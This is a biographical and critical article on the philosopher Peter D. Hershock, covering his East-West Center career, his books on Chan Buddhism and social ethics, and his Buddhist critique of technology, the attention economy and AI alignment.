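# Peter D. Hershock: career, books and writing on technology

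## Training and career in Honolulu

Peter D. Hershock is an American philosopher who has spent most of his working life at the East-West Center, a research and education institution in Honolulu. He uses Buddhist ideas to think about current problems, and since 1999 he has written about information technology and, later, artificial intelligence. People concerned with AI read him chiefly for *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) and for his disagreement with alignment, the common AI safety aim of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human interests and values. Hershock thinks that current human values are a large part of the problem, and that an AI faithful to them would not be safe.

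His work uses a few Buddhist terms. Chan is the Chinese Buddhist tradition that became Zen in Japan and Sŏn in Korea. Interdependence is the teaching that nothing exists on its own. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he calls this "relationality all the way down," meaning that relations come first and the separate things people seem to see are abstractions from them. Karma, which in everyday English means something like fate, is for Hershock how the values and intentions people keep acting on shape their later experiences and opportunities. He finds this hopeful because people who pay attention to the present can change where things are going.

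Hershock's academic field is comparative philosophy, which compares thinkers from different cultures and treats a Chinese or Indian text as a contribution to an argument as well as a document of its time. Hawaiʻi was a good place to learn it. Roger Ames, a translator of Chinese classics who taught at the University of Hawaiʻi, said in Education About Asia's *EAA Interview with Roger Ames and Betty Buck* (1999) that his university was one of the few in the world with a strong programme in the subject. Ames and Elizabeth (Betty) Buck of the East-West Center also said that the university had probably the largest concentration of expertise on Asia outside Asia. They were praising their own employers, but Ames's own route into Chinese philosophy, through Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and London, suggests how scattered the training was.

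### Zen practice and the doctorate

Hershock grew up Catholic. He told AI & Faith that at seven he was puzzled that God was everywhere, yet he could not point to God anywhere. He calls this his first koan, the kind of question that a Zen teacher sets and that reasoning alone does not settle. In 1978, long before he published on Buddhism, he began to practise with a Korean Zen teacher.

Hershock names Seung Sahn (1927–2004) as that first teacher. Seung Sahn, a master of the Jogye Order of Korean Sŏn, had moved to the United States in the 1970s. There he founded the Cambridge Zen Center near Harvard and the International Kwan Um School of Zen, and drew students from Harvard, Yale and Brown to his talks. Hershock told The Korea Times (2017) that one of those talks lasted twenty or thirty minutes, in "okay" English, and that at the end he could not think of a question Seung Sahn had not already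 answered.

Hershock received his doctorate in philosophy from the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa sixteen years after he took up the practice. His 323-leaf dissertation, *Liberating intimacy* (1994), treats Chan enlightenment as something that people realise with one another. A book under the same main title followed in 1996.

### The East-West Center and its programme for teachers

According to The Garden Island, a Hawaiʻi newspaper, University of Hawaiʻi faculty started the East-West Center, which employed him, in 1959, and the US Congress formally set it up the following year to strengthen American academic, cultural and political ties with Asia. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *East-West Center funding is at risk* (2025) put the federal contribution at $22 million a year, about 52% of the budget, when the State Department planned to end most of its spending on cultural and educational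 exchange.

Hershock's job there was in the Asian Studies Development Program (ASDP), which helps American colleges teach about Asia. The East-West Center's 2023 history of the programme gives its founding year as 1990, while the Center's page on the programme's mission gives 1991. According to the interview with Ames and Buck, who co-directed ASDP from the beginning, Victor Hao Li, then the Center's president, told national meetings of two-year and four-year colleges in 1990 that American education was responding too slowly to the growing importance of Asia, and asked them to help work out a remedy. The first course for teachers took place in the summer of 1991. These two events probably account for the different founding dates.

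The teachers who come to ASDP teach introductory sociology, religion, anthropology or literature, many of them at community colleges that cannot afford a full-time expert on Asia. They are not Asia specialists, and ASDP does not try to train them as such. It aims to put Asian material into courses that many students take anyway. The Center reasons that a separate major in Asian studies would reach only the few who chose it.

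A college usually joins by sending a team. Ames and Buck advised new colleges to start with a mix of two or three teachers and administrators, and to send others later, until enough colleagues on one campus shared the interest to sustain it. The team attends a residential institute in Honolulu called Infusing Asian Studies into the Undergraduate Curriculum. The first institute brought together forty teachers from fifteen mainland colleges for three weeks; since 2017 the institutes have lasted two. Participants hear lectures on a region's history, religion, politics and arts, watch films and visit museums, and they must produce something for their teaching or their college, such as a syllabus, a course module or a written plan. Longer institutes, with money from the National Endowment for the Humanities (a federal agency), cover one subject in more depth. The subject was Buddhist Asia in 2015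 and women in Buddhism in 2023.

The field seminars come after Honolulu. A group, typically fourteen to sixteen people in the early years, spends two to five weeks in an Asian country such as China, India or Korea, attending lectures at local universities and visiting factories, villages and historic sites. ASDP also runs two- or three-day workshops on mainland campuses, and it has made some of its partner colleges, thirteen by 1999, into regional centres that mentor nearby colleges. For the first five years, the Center paid most of the bills and the university supplied most of the lecturers. When Congress cut funding for international exchange, ASDP turned to private donors, including the Luce, Freeman and Korea foundations.

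The programme grew a good deal over Hershock's time there:

| | 1999 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 650 alumni of institutes and field seminars | over 3,500 faculty |
| Institutions | about 250, in 48 states | more than 500, in 49 states |
| Residential institutes to date | not given | 69 |

The number of institutions doubled. The number of people seems to have grown more than fivefold, but the true growth must be smaller, because the 1999 figure excludes people who had attended only a workshop, while the 2023 figure appears to include participants in any ASDP activity. These totals also don't measure how much teaching changed. When the interviewer raised the programme's long-range impact in 1999, Ames and Buck called it "the $64,000 question". They had letters from grateful teachers and examples of partner colleges that had won their own grants, and they were still surveying their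 alumni.

### Hershock's posts

The publisher's page for Hershock's *Liberating Intimacy* lists him as project fellow of ASDP, so he held that post by 1996. Three years later Ames and Buck put him first among the four staff members they considered largely responsible for the programme's success. An East-West Center staff page, which must date from 2021 or later judging by the books it lists, gives his title as manager. He designed and directed the programmes for college teachers, helped to run seminars for education leaders on globalisation, equity and diversity, and had recently helped to launch the Center's initiative on humane AI. By September 2023 he was director. He was also adjunct graduate faculty in philosophy at the university, according to Ngakpa International's *Peter D. Hershock*.

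The directorship seems to have ended in 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Contemporary Asias* lists him as project director of a four-week ASDP institute scheduled for June and July of that year. In August, Chris Scammell's *The Buddhism & AI Initiative*, a post announcing a venture Hershock had co-founded, still gave his title as director. By November, Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* called him an adjunct senior fellow of the Center, and in March 2026 the Buddhist magazine Tricycle called him a past director. Scammell may have used an old title, in which case the change came before August. None of these sources gives a reason for the change.

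Ames, one of the two people who ran ASDP when Hershock joined, later edited *Philosophies of Place* (2019) with him, in which writers from several traditions discuss what a place is. They also edited a 2021 volume on the Confucian concept of the person, whose title raises the question of whether people are "human beings" or "human becomings". With a third editor they produced *Confucianism and Deweyan Pragmatism* (2021), which draws on Confucian thought and the work of the American philosopher John Dewey for help with international politics. These books are comparative philosophy of the kind that the Honolulu department practised, and the subtitle of the last includes the word "interdependence". American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center* credits him with more than fifty articles and chapters and, as author or editor, more than fifteen books.

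### Work with Buddhist and interfaith groups on AI

Since leaving the directorship, Hershock has kept up several roles outside the Center. He advises AI & Faith, an organisation that runs mostly interfaith projects on the ethics of AI. Its *Buddhism* page lists him among its experts, along with Scammell and Alex Sarkissian, two of his partners in the newer venture. American University describes him as a founding member of Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI. This may be another name for the newer venture, whose contact address includes the words "engaged buddhists".

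The Buddhism & AI Initiative went public in August 2025. Scammell had been chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and had lived in a Tibetan Buddhist monastery there. He met Hershock through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing AI more intelligent than humans and that gave the Initiative its first funding. The other core team members were Sarkissian, a startup founder who became a Buddhist chaplain; Ryan Stagg, who had worked on digital strategy for the Mind & Life Institute, an organisation close to the Dalai Lama; and Austin Pick, a former administrator at Naropa University, a Buddhist college in Colorado.

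Scammell wrote that the point was to get Buddhists "up to speed" on AI. He argued that Buddhists have studied the mind for 2,600 years and so have something to offer on intelligence and consciousness, and that figures like the Dalai Lama have moral influence in world affairs. Yet he thought Buddhists were much less ready than the Catholic Church to join talks on governing AI. He also expected AI to bring hard times and thought meditation might help people prepare for them. According to the Buddhism & AI Initiative's own announcement, the team would first map who was already doing what, then work out with others what a good future might look like, and only then raise money for particular projects.

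Most of what it has published comes from the mapping. By the autumn of 2025 the team had talked with over a hundred teachers, monastics, researchers and technologists, and it reported the results in the Buddhism & AI Initiative's *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*. Everyone voiced some concern about AI. Many worried about the speed of development and about an economy that rewards capturing attention, and nearly all agreed that current AI cannot replace the parts of Buddhist practice that depend on a teacher and a community. People were more open to using AI for translation and personal study, and one priest already used chatbots as a sort of "functional Buddha".

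It is doubtful how well this represents Buddhists at large. The team warned that it had heard mainly from English speakers in North America, Europe and parts of Asia, and that people already interested in technology and social questions were more likely to take part. Scammell estimated that about half of the world's 600 million Buddhists live in China, and in his launch post he was still asking for Chinese speakers who could help extend the map there.

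In 2026 the Initiative expanded its teaching. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *Our Section of the Wall* describes workshops in which Buddhist communities learn in simple terms what AI is and discuss how it affects attention, intention and power. The team was then extending these workshops across the United States and Europe, and had also spent months enlarging its map of the field. The Initiative held public online discussions with Tricycle. Hershock was on the March panel, which discussed what a "right relationship" with AI would be, and Tricycle's *Can AI Help Your Practice (And Should It)?* announced another discussion for July. Buddhismus Austria's *Buddhismus & KI* listed him among the speakers for a July summit at Gomde, a retreat centre in the Austrian Prealps. The Initiative publicised the summit, but Buddhistdoor Global's *Buddhist Scholars and Technologists to Gather in Austria for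 July Conference* reported that the organisers were the retreat centre's own body, a Buddhist college and the research centre of the Italian Buddhist Union.

In October 2025, Hershock was a guest speaker at the thirty-ninth Mind & Life Dialogue, "Minds, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics", in Dharamsala, India, the Dalai Lama's seat. The Dialogues bring Western scientists together with Buddhist contemplatives, on the theory that each side can learn from how the other works. Another participant, the linguist and AI critic Emily Bender, wrote in *Reflecting on "AI" in the Himalayan foothills* that twenty faculty met for six sessions over three days, with panels of four in the first five and everyone together in the last. At the end of the first session, a monastic in the audience asked what AI was. Bender enjoyed the company of the monks and nuns but complained that many speakers used "AI"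 all week without defining it, some meaning chatbots and others imagined future minds.

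## Books on Chan Buddhism and social ethics

Hershock's later writing on schools, economies and machines depends on an account of what a person is. He developed this account from Chan texts in *Person as Narration* (1994), an article published the year he received his doctorate, and at book length in *Liberating Intimacy* (1996).

### Persons without a centre

Buddhists deny that things exist independently. Hershock thinks that without independent existence, a person can't be a separate individual who then enters into relations with others, as most people assume. The doctrine of no-self rules out both a permanent soul and the idea that a person is just a body that ends at death. The Buddha taught that a person arises when form, feeling, impulses, perceptions and consciousness occur together, and that none of the five can exist without the rest. The traditional image is of sheaves stacked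 in a field, where the others fall if one is taken away.

Other interpreters accept this much, but Hershock thinks they don't take it far enough. Joanna Macy, who read Buddhism through systems theory, described persons as open systems that their surroundings help to define. David Hall and Roger Ames, the co-director of ASDP, described Confucian persons as focuses in a field of relations. Hershock prefers both views to the isolated ego, but he thinks each still keeps a centre. Macy's person is still a point around which experience gathers, and Hall and Ames's account requires an observer who stands outside the field and tells one focus from another. He objects for the same reason to an old Buddhist comparison of a person to an onion, which has layers but no core, because people still imagine themselves gathered around the missing core. He prefers the East Asian image of emptiness as open sky.

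To show what this means for suffering, Hershock retells a story from the *Therīgāthā*, a collection of verses by early Buddhist nuns. A young woman called Kisagotami has lost her child and gone mad with grief. She carries the body from house to house, asking for medicine to revive it. The Buddha tells her to bring him four or five mustard seeds from a house where nobody has died. She tries every house in the village and comes back without the seeds, and her mind clears.

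Hershock objects to the usual moral of Kisagotami's story, that everybody grieves, because it makes grief a single universal thing of which each person has a sample. He draws two other lessons: that no place is safe from change, which also means that no misery is permanent, and that Kisagotami recovers because she has visited her neighbours. He imagines one family telling her about Sanjaya, an eldest son who broke his back on a hunting trip in the year he was to marry, and whose father still cannot smile. Her story includes her neighbours' stories, and by listening she lets her neighbours back into it. Hershock invented Sanjaya, so the original story allows this reading but does not require it.

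On this view, a death has no fixed meaning. Its meaning depends on how it affects all the lives connected to it, so nobody's suffering is theirs alone. Hershock then applies this view to persons. He calls a person a "narration", meaning the whole unfolding story, with its other characters, places and times. The "I" that seems to be telling the story is one part of it, as a voice-over is one part of a film.

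For Hershock, karma connects a person to the rest of the story. Because intentions shape circumstances, he sees no line between what people are and are not responsible for. In 1994 he applied this to the crisis in Somalia, the siege of Sarajevo and the murders of foreign tourists in Florida. He writes that people who did not share intentions conducive to such a world would have been born in a different one.

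That sounds like blaming the victims, but Hershock denies that karma is payback, because no separate self exists to earn a punishment and later receive it. He describes karma as an opportunity to work out a troubled relationship. This removes the idea that people deserve what happens to them, but it also makes everybody answerable for everything, and he offers no way in the article to distinguish the person who fired a shell from the person it hit. His social ethics has the same difficulty.

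### Enlightenment as conduct

Hershock's *Liberating Intimacy* mainly claims that if suffering is not a private inner state, its end cannot be one either. Enlightenment, he argues, changes how a whole world of relationships is going. He relies chiefly on Huineng, whom the Chan tradition counts as its sixth patriarch and who said that Buddhist conduct is itself the Buddha.

Hershock distinguishes between conduct that leans toward the "societal" and conduct that leans toward the "social." When conduct is more societal, people regulate their dealings by rules that apply to everyone, and they value control, certainty and security. When it is more social, they improvise with one another and accept that this leaves them vulnerable. Hershock considers Chan enlightenment social in this sense.

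In Hershock's account, Chan is marked by response without hesitation. Linji, a ninth-century master, spoke of a "true person of no rank", and in his verbal contests with students, anyone who paused to weigh the options failed. Hershock explains that the hesitating student still believes in a real difference between himself and the buddhas. For a similar reason, he translates *dunwu*, a Chan term usually translated as "sudden awakening", as "readiness to awaken". He thinks it describes people's willingness to respond and has little to do with speed.

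A short exchange shows the kind of response Hershock has in mind. Someone asks the master Baizhang the meaning of the "middle path", the Buddhist term for a way that avoids extremes. Baizhang answers that it means "boundaries". If there were no boundaries, he adds, where would a middle come from? The questioner presumably wanted a definition. Baizhang instead points out that a middle exists only for someone who has marked two edges, and Hershock says that people mark such edges whenever they sort the world into what they crave and what they detest. Once they stop, there is no middle to look for. The reply is itself improvised conduct, because it addresses this questioner's assumption instead of reciting doctrine.

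### Historical Chan or new philosophy

Reviewers disagreed about how much of this is really Chan. Heine (1998), in *Ch'an Enlightenment and Social Virtuosity*, thought the book mainly aimed to refute the stereotype that Chan is elitist. He admired its originality but warned that its basic claims "may begin to unravel as so much wistful, wishful thinking". He added that his criticisms did not necessarily mean he disagreed.

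John McRae, a historian of Chan, was harsher, writing in the *Journal of Asian Studies* that the book's methodological shortcomings made it useless. Hershock replied, McRae answered, and the journal printed both letters as *Communications to the Editor*. McRae complained that Hershock relied on a handful of primary sources, ignored current research, tended to read his own ideas into his translations, and treated the words in a text as the words of the master it names. The exchange about boundaries supports the last complaint. Hershock cites it from a treatise under the name of Baizhang Huaihai, but scholars generally attribute that treatise to Dazhu Huihai, a different pupil of the same teacher.

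Hershock did not deny that he had left out the scholarly apparatus. He said he had written the book to learn from Chan, not to comment on it, and had improvised terms like "narration" for people who practise today. He compared the book McRae wanted to jazz musicology, and his own to playing in a club. He also argued that separating scholarship from practice goes against Buddhism itself, citing as an example Huineng, an illiterate wood-seller who had only overheard a few verses of the Diamond Sutra. But in the same letter he conceded that Huineng's story is hagiography that developed over centuries. The story is therefore good evidence of what later Chan writers admired, but not that an unlearned man understood more than the learned.

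McRae then agreed to judge the book as "creative Buddhist philosophy" and praised Hershock's gifts for it, but he thought the book fell short by that standard too. He said that Hershock had not engaged with other Buddhist philosophers, such as Sung Bae Park, and that his understanding came from a widely available reading of early Buddhism that had little specifically to do with Chan. McRae also noted that Hershock wrote the Chinese character for "revolve" where he meant "transmit". He called the slip minor and Hershock's Chinese citations reliable overall, but the word matters because Hershock relies on an analysis of it when he says that Chan masters "narrate" mind, where other translators say they transmit it.

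Brook Ziporyn, in *Social Virtuosity in Ch'an Buddhism* (1998), was much warmer. He thought Hershock was plainly right about the importance of relations between people in Chinese Buddhist thought. He also welcomed Hershock's taking Chan masters at their word when other scholars had begun to treat their sayings as an ideological smokescreen. But he saw a risk of "shameless gerrymandering" and doubted some of the translations. Hershock renders *wuwei*, or "non-action", as conduct free of precedent, whereas Chinese writers seem often to use it for unthinking agreement with precedent.

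Ziporyn raised a more serious objection, which accepts Hershock's premises. If relations make up all experience, then a monk meditating alone is in relation too, and Ziporyn asks why enlightenment should require literal dealings with other people. Part of an answer appears in Hershock's letter about McRae's review, where he writes that Chan practice is social because of the direction it gives to interdependence, not because people do it in company. On this view, a solitary monk's practice can count as social. But it also becomes harder to tell who is enlightened by watching how they treat others, and much of the theory's appeal is that enlightenment can be judged this way.

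The critics have the better case on the historical question. When Hershock writes about what *dunwu* or *wuwei* means in old Chinese texts, he makes claims that a philologist can check, and calling the book an improvisation doesn't exempt them. His view of persons is less vulnerable to this criticism because it rests on no-self and interdependence, which all Buddhists accept in some form. People can assess that view as philosophy whatever the Chan masters said.

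He wrote two more books on the tradition, both introductions. *Chan Buddhism* (2005) supplies much of the background that *Liberating Intimacy* left out. It covers Indian Buddhism, the first Chinese schools and four exemplary masters (Bodhidharma, Huineng, Mazu and Linji), followed by a chapter on practice and one on who Chan is for today. It also returns to the difference between Indian and Chinese ideas about death, which McRae had hoped the earlier book would pursue. *Public Zen, Personal Zen* (2014) covers Zen in Japan, both as an institution and in the lives of individual teachers.

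### Why good is not good enough

Hershock's *Buddhism in the Public Sphere* (2006) applies the relational view to public policy. Its eight chapters cover the environment, health, trade, the media, religion and politics, international relations, terrorism and education. He had already written about the media in *Reinventing the Wheel*. He admits that traditional Buddhism has no teachings on institutional health care or human rights, so he calls the book a set of improvisations. He says at the start that he will not recommend particular institutions.

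He instead recommends conduct he calls virtuosity. The Buddhist term is *kuśala*, usually translated as "skilful" or "wholesome". Hershock takes it to mean conduct that is excellent, not merely good, and that keeps raising its own standard, as a fine musician's playing does. In the 2006 book he compares people who want to relieve suffering to master improvisers playing in a group. They add a rhythm or a melody that lets everyone hear the existing music differently, which shifts the whole group without telling the other musicians what to play.

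Good results are not enough, because people judge them by values they already hold, and those values may have helped cause the trouble. A virtuoso therefore has to revise the standards for a good result as well as meet them. Hershock's *Valuing Diversity* (2012) opens with a global example. By many of the usual measures, things were going well: humanity could grow more than enough food for everyone, people were living longer than ever, and literacy was at a historic high. Yet more than 800 million people were chronically hungry, 2.6 billion lacked adequate sanitation, and the richest 2% held half the world's wealth. Ten years later, in an interview published as *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI and the Perspectives Offered by Buddhism* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), he said much the same about good intentions. He said that people whose values conflict can end up in hell after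 taking what looked like the way up.

The comparison with music makes the idea look a little better than it is. Musicians playing together can usually hear whether a new line has helped, and they roughly agree on what would count as helping, but citizens often don't agree on that. Voters also have little to check a policy against when the standard keeps changing, and Hershock makes this worse by refusing to recommend institutions. He does say, however, that he would look for what he calls diversity in an improving society.

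### Diversity and equity

Hershock uses "diversity" for a quality of the relations among things that differ, one that nobody can see at a glance or impose. He uses "variety" for what people mostly mean by diversity, the number of different kinds of thing in one place, and points out in the 2012 book that counting kinds doesn't show why more should be better. *Practising Diversity in Education* quotes a definition from his keynote address to teachers of Asian studies, *Valuing Diversity: Buddhist Reflections on Equity and Education* (Hershock, 2015), in which diversity is the degree to which differences become a basis for "mutual contribution to sustainably shared flourishing".

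A zoo and an ecosystem can hold the same species in the same numbers, as Ellison (2022) observes in *Diversity is not heterogeneity, and the difference matters*, but the species affect one another only in the ecosystem. The zoo's animals would starve without their keepers. In Hershock's terms, the zoo has variety and the ecosystem has diversity. Ellison, an ecologist, instead calls the zoo "diverse" and the ecosystem "heterogeneous", so Hershock's usage is a proposal rather than settled scientific vocabulary. A college that admits students from many countries likewise has variety, and it has diversity when those students change what the others can learn.

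Hershock finds an older version of his idea of diversity in Fazang (643–712), a philosopher of the Chinese Huayan school. In Fazang's example, a piece of lumber becomes a rafter only when a builder fits it to other pieces, and each piece contributes to the roof because it differs from the rest. Readers can follow the point without accepting Fazang's metaphysics. In an interview excerpted in Scharf's *Buddhism and the practices of contemporary education* (2012), Hershock said that he got his notion of diversity from Buddhist ideas of non-duality but could explain it without mentioning them.

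Hershock writes that species in an ecosystem promote one another's welfare, but this is hard to say of an owl and the voles it eats. For people he adds a condition, telling Richard that everyone's right to differ *from* others comes with an obligation to differ *for* them, "in ways that they deem valuable". Differing for others means doing something for them that they could not have done alone, rather than only adding to variety, and they judge whether it was worth having.

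Hershock titled one chapter of *Valuing Diversity* "Delinking Equity and Equality". He defines equity as the pursuit of ever better inclusion, with no end point, and he cares about whether people are in a position to contribute to one another's lives. The usual approach instead ranks individuals or groups by what they have and compensates those who have less through no fault of their own. He thinks this is better than not caring about distribution, but two people can hold equal shares and have nothing to do with each other. In 2006 he had already written that the best hedge against poverty is to make sure everyone has something valuable to contribute.

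A reviewer in the *Journal of Value Inquiry* called *Valuing Diversity* an important book that shows why diversity is one of the greatest challenges of the time and begins to lay the conceptual groundwork for a world that values it. Hershock describes his account modestly, likening it to performance notes for improvised music rather than an engineer's master plan.

### What becomes of individual rights

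A liberal reader is likely to worry about what this means for the individual. A right protects people whether or not they contribute anything. In a thriving family business, for example, one daughter might work the longest hours for the least money, even though the family is close and everyone values her work. A comparison of hours and pay would show that she is getting a bad deal, and a right to leave would let her go. Someone who looked only at the quality of the relationships, particularly her father, might miss the problem.

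Hershock gives this worry some support when he discusses Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice who in 1928 called the right to be let alone the most comprehensive of rights. Hershock calls the claim "sobering" and thinks it comes from treating individuals as more basic than their relations. On that view, people can escape the consequences of their actions by putting enough distance between themselves and what they did. This is a fair criticism of a thief, but the daughter may need exactly that distance.

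Hershock answers in the conversation with Richard that the individual is a "very powerful philosophical fiction". Together with the fiction of equality, it helped people struggle free of roles that others had assigned them, particularly those based on gender and ethnicity. But he thinks fictions are useful only for a time, and that this one is "due for retirement". He compares the change to the one Copernicus began, as he had in 1994. People still see the sun rise and set, but they have learned to act on what they know about the earth's motion. Similarly, he says, there is now tremendous evidence, even at the subatomic level, that separate things are abstractions from relations.

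The comparison does not fully support Hershock's conclusion. Even if individuals are abstractions, so are national borders and bank balances, and people still need them for many purposes. Whether to give up the idea of the individual depends on whether it is still useful, and many women and members of minorities still live in roles that others have assigned to them. Hershock himself relies on the idea when he compares shares to show how unjust the world is, as with the 14% of people who use 85% of its resources. He also writes that possessing universal rights in the abstract is no compensation for suffering wrongs in fact. That is true, but it is at least as good a reason to enforce the rights as to look beyond them.

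Hershock would give up less in practice than the word "retirement" suggests. He told Richard that having freedom of choice is better than not having it, and that people can go on wanting to be unique. But he thinks choice and fair shares are not enough. The rule about differing for others helps the daughter, because both she and her family must find their arrangement valuable. If she says it does her no good, it fails Hershock's own test. But that protects her only if her family has to listen to her, and obliging them to listen is a large part of what rights are for.

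## How Hershock came to write about information technology and AI

Hershock traces his interest in technology to Bali in the mid-1980s. He told AI & Faith that children there could talk about *MacGyver*, an American television series, but did not know the *Mahābhārata*, an epic of their own Hindu tradition. He thought that television was taking people's consciousness, much as colonial powers had once taken land and labour from places like Bali.

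One traveller's memory, told decades later, proves little about Balinese children in general, but it gave Hershock the subject of *Reinventing the Wheel* (1999). This was his second book, although the interviewer calls it his first; the publisher's page for it already credits him with *Liberating Intimacy*.

### Tools and technologies

An early section of the book is titled "The Imagined Neutrality of Technology". Hershock thinks a device may be neutral but a technology is not. People usually assume that because television can carry a sermon or a game show, any harm must come from whoever chooses the programmes. Thrasher and Mouradian (2011) quote his distinction in *Reorienting our Wheel*, a student paper on the book. A household can throw out any piece of equipment it owns, but "television cannot simply be unplugged and given away to the Salvation Army". A family that gives its set away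 still lives among people who spend their evenings watching television, in a country whose politicians campaign on it.

He put the distinction more formally in a working paper, *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology* (2020), which cites the 1999 book in a footnote for the longer discussion. A tool extends someone's capacity for a particular kind of work, and people can judge it by how well it does that work. They also have what he calls "exit rights", because they can stop using it. A technology is a system of practices and values that changes why people do things as well as how. People take part in it whether or not they own the devices, so they cannot really leave. Hershock thinks people can fully judge a technology only by asking how it affects their relations with one another and with the world.

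The smartphone illustrates the difference between tools and technologies, but it also makes that difference harder to maintain. Anyone can leave a phone in a drawer. But once friends arrange to meet by message, and banks and employers expect everyone to have an app, a person without a phone has to live by arrangements made for people with one. Hershock wrote in 2020 that people can always opt out of a tool, however essential it seems, and he counted even electricity grids as tools. In *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay informed by his work, the Buddhism & AI Initiative concedes that a tool like the smartphone can become practically impossible to refuse. That is more believable, but it makes the difference between tools and technologies one of degree, so the useful question about any device is how hard it is to do without.

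Hershock uses the distinction to argue that safer devices are not enough. In the 2020 paper he imagines guns that recognise their registered owners, so that a child could not fire a parent's gun. He calls such fixes "impotent" against a wider risk, people's readiness to hurt one another from a distance, which he thinks weapons technology encourages in violent homes and between hostile states. But he accepts that nobody can carry out a mass shooting without a gun. A lock that kept guns from some would-be killers would save lives without changing their readiness to hurt people.

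### What control costs

In *Reinventing the Wheel* (1999), Hershock blames the harm on a bias toward control. Barnhart (2001), reviewing the book in *Philosophy East and West*, explains this with the example of a sledgehammer. The hammer makes it easier to break a rock, but the person swinging it has less to do with the rock than someone who handles it, and the rock's size and shape come to depend on what the person swinging the hammer wants. As technologies of control spread, more of the world is shaped by what people want. Hershock distinguishes such wanting from desiring, which includes some respect for the thing desired. He expects people whose surroundings conform to their wants to become self-absorbed. He also expects them to find life meaningless, because such a world reflects what they want but gives them no reason for wanting it.

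He also argued that technology fails by its own standards. According to Thrasher and Mouradian, he wrote that people in societies with cars and buses spend more time travelling than people who walk or cycle, and that the working week of native Hawaiians rose from as little as twenty hours to more than fifty-five after colonization. The first claim is a fair test of whether speed saves time, though people with cars may travel more because they can reach more places they want to go. The second is weak evidence about the effects of technology alone, because foreign diseases killed most native Hawaiians in the same period, which would have changed the survivors' working lives regardless of what machines arrived.

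In his 1999 article *Changing the Way Society Changes*, Hershock called the successes of social activism ironic because activists owed them to values they shared with the technological forces they opposed. He wanted people to practise appreciating their circumstances instead of controlling them, and he thought Buddhist training could teach this. He did not tell people to give up technology, and compared doing so to jumping out of a car at highway speed.

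### The colonization of consciousness

Graham (2000) explains in a review of *Reinventing the Wheel* that Hershock compares the media to a colonizer, people's minds to a colony, and "attention-energy" to the resource drained from it. Hershock's chapter on the "new colonialism" starts with the old empires, which extended their control by making people dependent, then moves to economic development and finally to consciousness. He thinks the media take attention that people once gave to their families and communities. People come home from work exhausted and unwind in front of a screen, when they might have turned to one another. In the end, he writes, they are "living beside strangers" instead of among neighbours.

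Hershock argues that television deadens people by capturing their attention and shaping their conduct, whatever is on. This fits oddly with his observation that children in Bali knew an American story and not a Hindu one. If the local station had shown the *Mahābhārata* as a serial, they would have known the epic, but on the book's theory they would have lost just as much attention. He also likens Western values such as individuality and autonomy to the germs that European sailors brought to Hawaiʻi, which suggests that content does matter. He could reply that television teaches individualism whatever the programme, because each viewer can sit alone and pick a channel. But that would be harder to show than the loss of time, and it is less true of a village that shares one set.

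Graham called the book "basically a long and subjective argument" for community. He thought most people already knew the argument, but that Hershock's detailed analyses of modern life made it interesting. His main objection came from having lived in a small community that put relationships before individuals, where alcohol and a few domineering people set the tone for everyone else. He said he first felt the "limitless appreciation" that Hershock recommends on the day he moved out. He added that modern media also give people information they can use to greatly improve their lives.

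Graham's evidence is as personal as the evidence he complains about, but it damages Hershock's argument. Hershock could reply that a community run by bullies is not what he means by relationship. But then the attention that television takes from a community is a loss only if the community was using it well, and he would have to show that this was usually so. Barnhart pointed out that people had made similar complaints about cars, radio and modern medicine, and that Hershock sees information technology as the perfection of something much older. A. Charles Muller (2001) published a four-page review of *Reinventing the Wheel* in *Religious Studies Review*.

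### China and the Humane AI Initiative

Hershock was writing about the attention economy, the business of capturing and directing people's attention, well before he turned to AI. The 2020 working paper cites fourteen pages on it in *Valuing Diversity* (2012). A 2017–18 fellowship from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, changed his focus. It took him to China for six months, where he saw people take up smartphones and social media at a speed he considered unprecedented. He told AI & Faith that this convinced him the rest of the world was heading the same way with AI, and that people needed to "put the brakes on". He began a book about how the attention economy and AI together would affect people and societies, apparently the one he published in 2021.

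By July 2021 Hershock was also directing the Humane AI Initiative, according to the East-West Center news release *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021). The Initiative was meant to give people from different cultures a place to compare their ideas of what it means to align AI with human values. At a symposium he organised in Hawaiʻi in autumn 2019, one speaker said that Koreans were thinking about where AI belonged in the social hierarchy, the Chinese hoped for harmony between human and artificial intelligence, and the Japanese wanted something like a partnership.

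The Initiative also ran a working paper series, which the East-West Center intended as a way for authors to get comments on new research and opinion. An editorial board reviewed submissions. The Center lists three papers, one by Maria Stefania Cataleta on human rights and two by Hershock.

Hershock's *Inequality, Social Cohesion and the Post-Pandemic Acceleration of Intelligent Technology* (2020) came out early in the COVID-19 pandemic and concerns schools. In 2017, about 13% of American undergraduates took all their courses online. By early May 2020, nearly every student in the country, from kindergarten up, was doing so. Hershock argues that people can in theory stay off social media, but children have to go to school. If schooling moves onto commercial platforms, children will learn how to behave with others in a setting that companies have designed for profit. They will have no way to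 opt out, which makes schooling a clearer case of missing exit rights than the smartphone.

His neuroscience is less convincing. He credits the mirror neuron system with letting people register another person's actions and feelings as if they were their own, and he cites evidence that asynchronous digital contact, such as a message read later, fails to activate it. He concludes from this that mostly digital schooling will leave children with a deficit in social learning. But the evidence doesn't cover live video lessons, because they aren't asynchronous.

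### An attention economy that learns

In February 2020 Hershock gave a talk, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, at Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions. He published much the same account that year in the *Hualin International Journal of Buddhist Studies*, under the title *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*. Both start from the political economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that information uses up attention, so a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention.

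In what Hershock calls the attention economy 1.0, newspapers and broadcasters gathered a mass audience and sold its attention to advertisers. In the attention economy 2.0, the internet and the smartphone let companies address each person separately. Users consume what an algorithm recommends, and everything they do online becomes data that trains it to recommend better. Networks also become more valuable to their members as they grow, so a few firms take nearly all the gains. Hershock cites a 2017 news report that 83% of new online advertising revenue worldwide was going to Google and Facebook.

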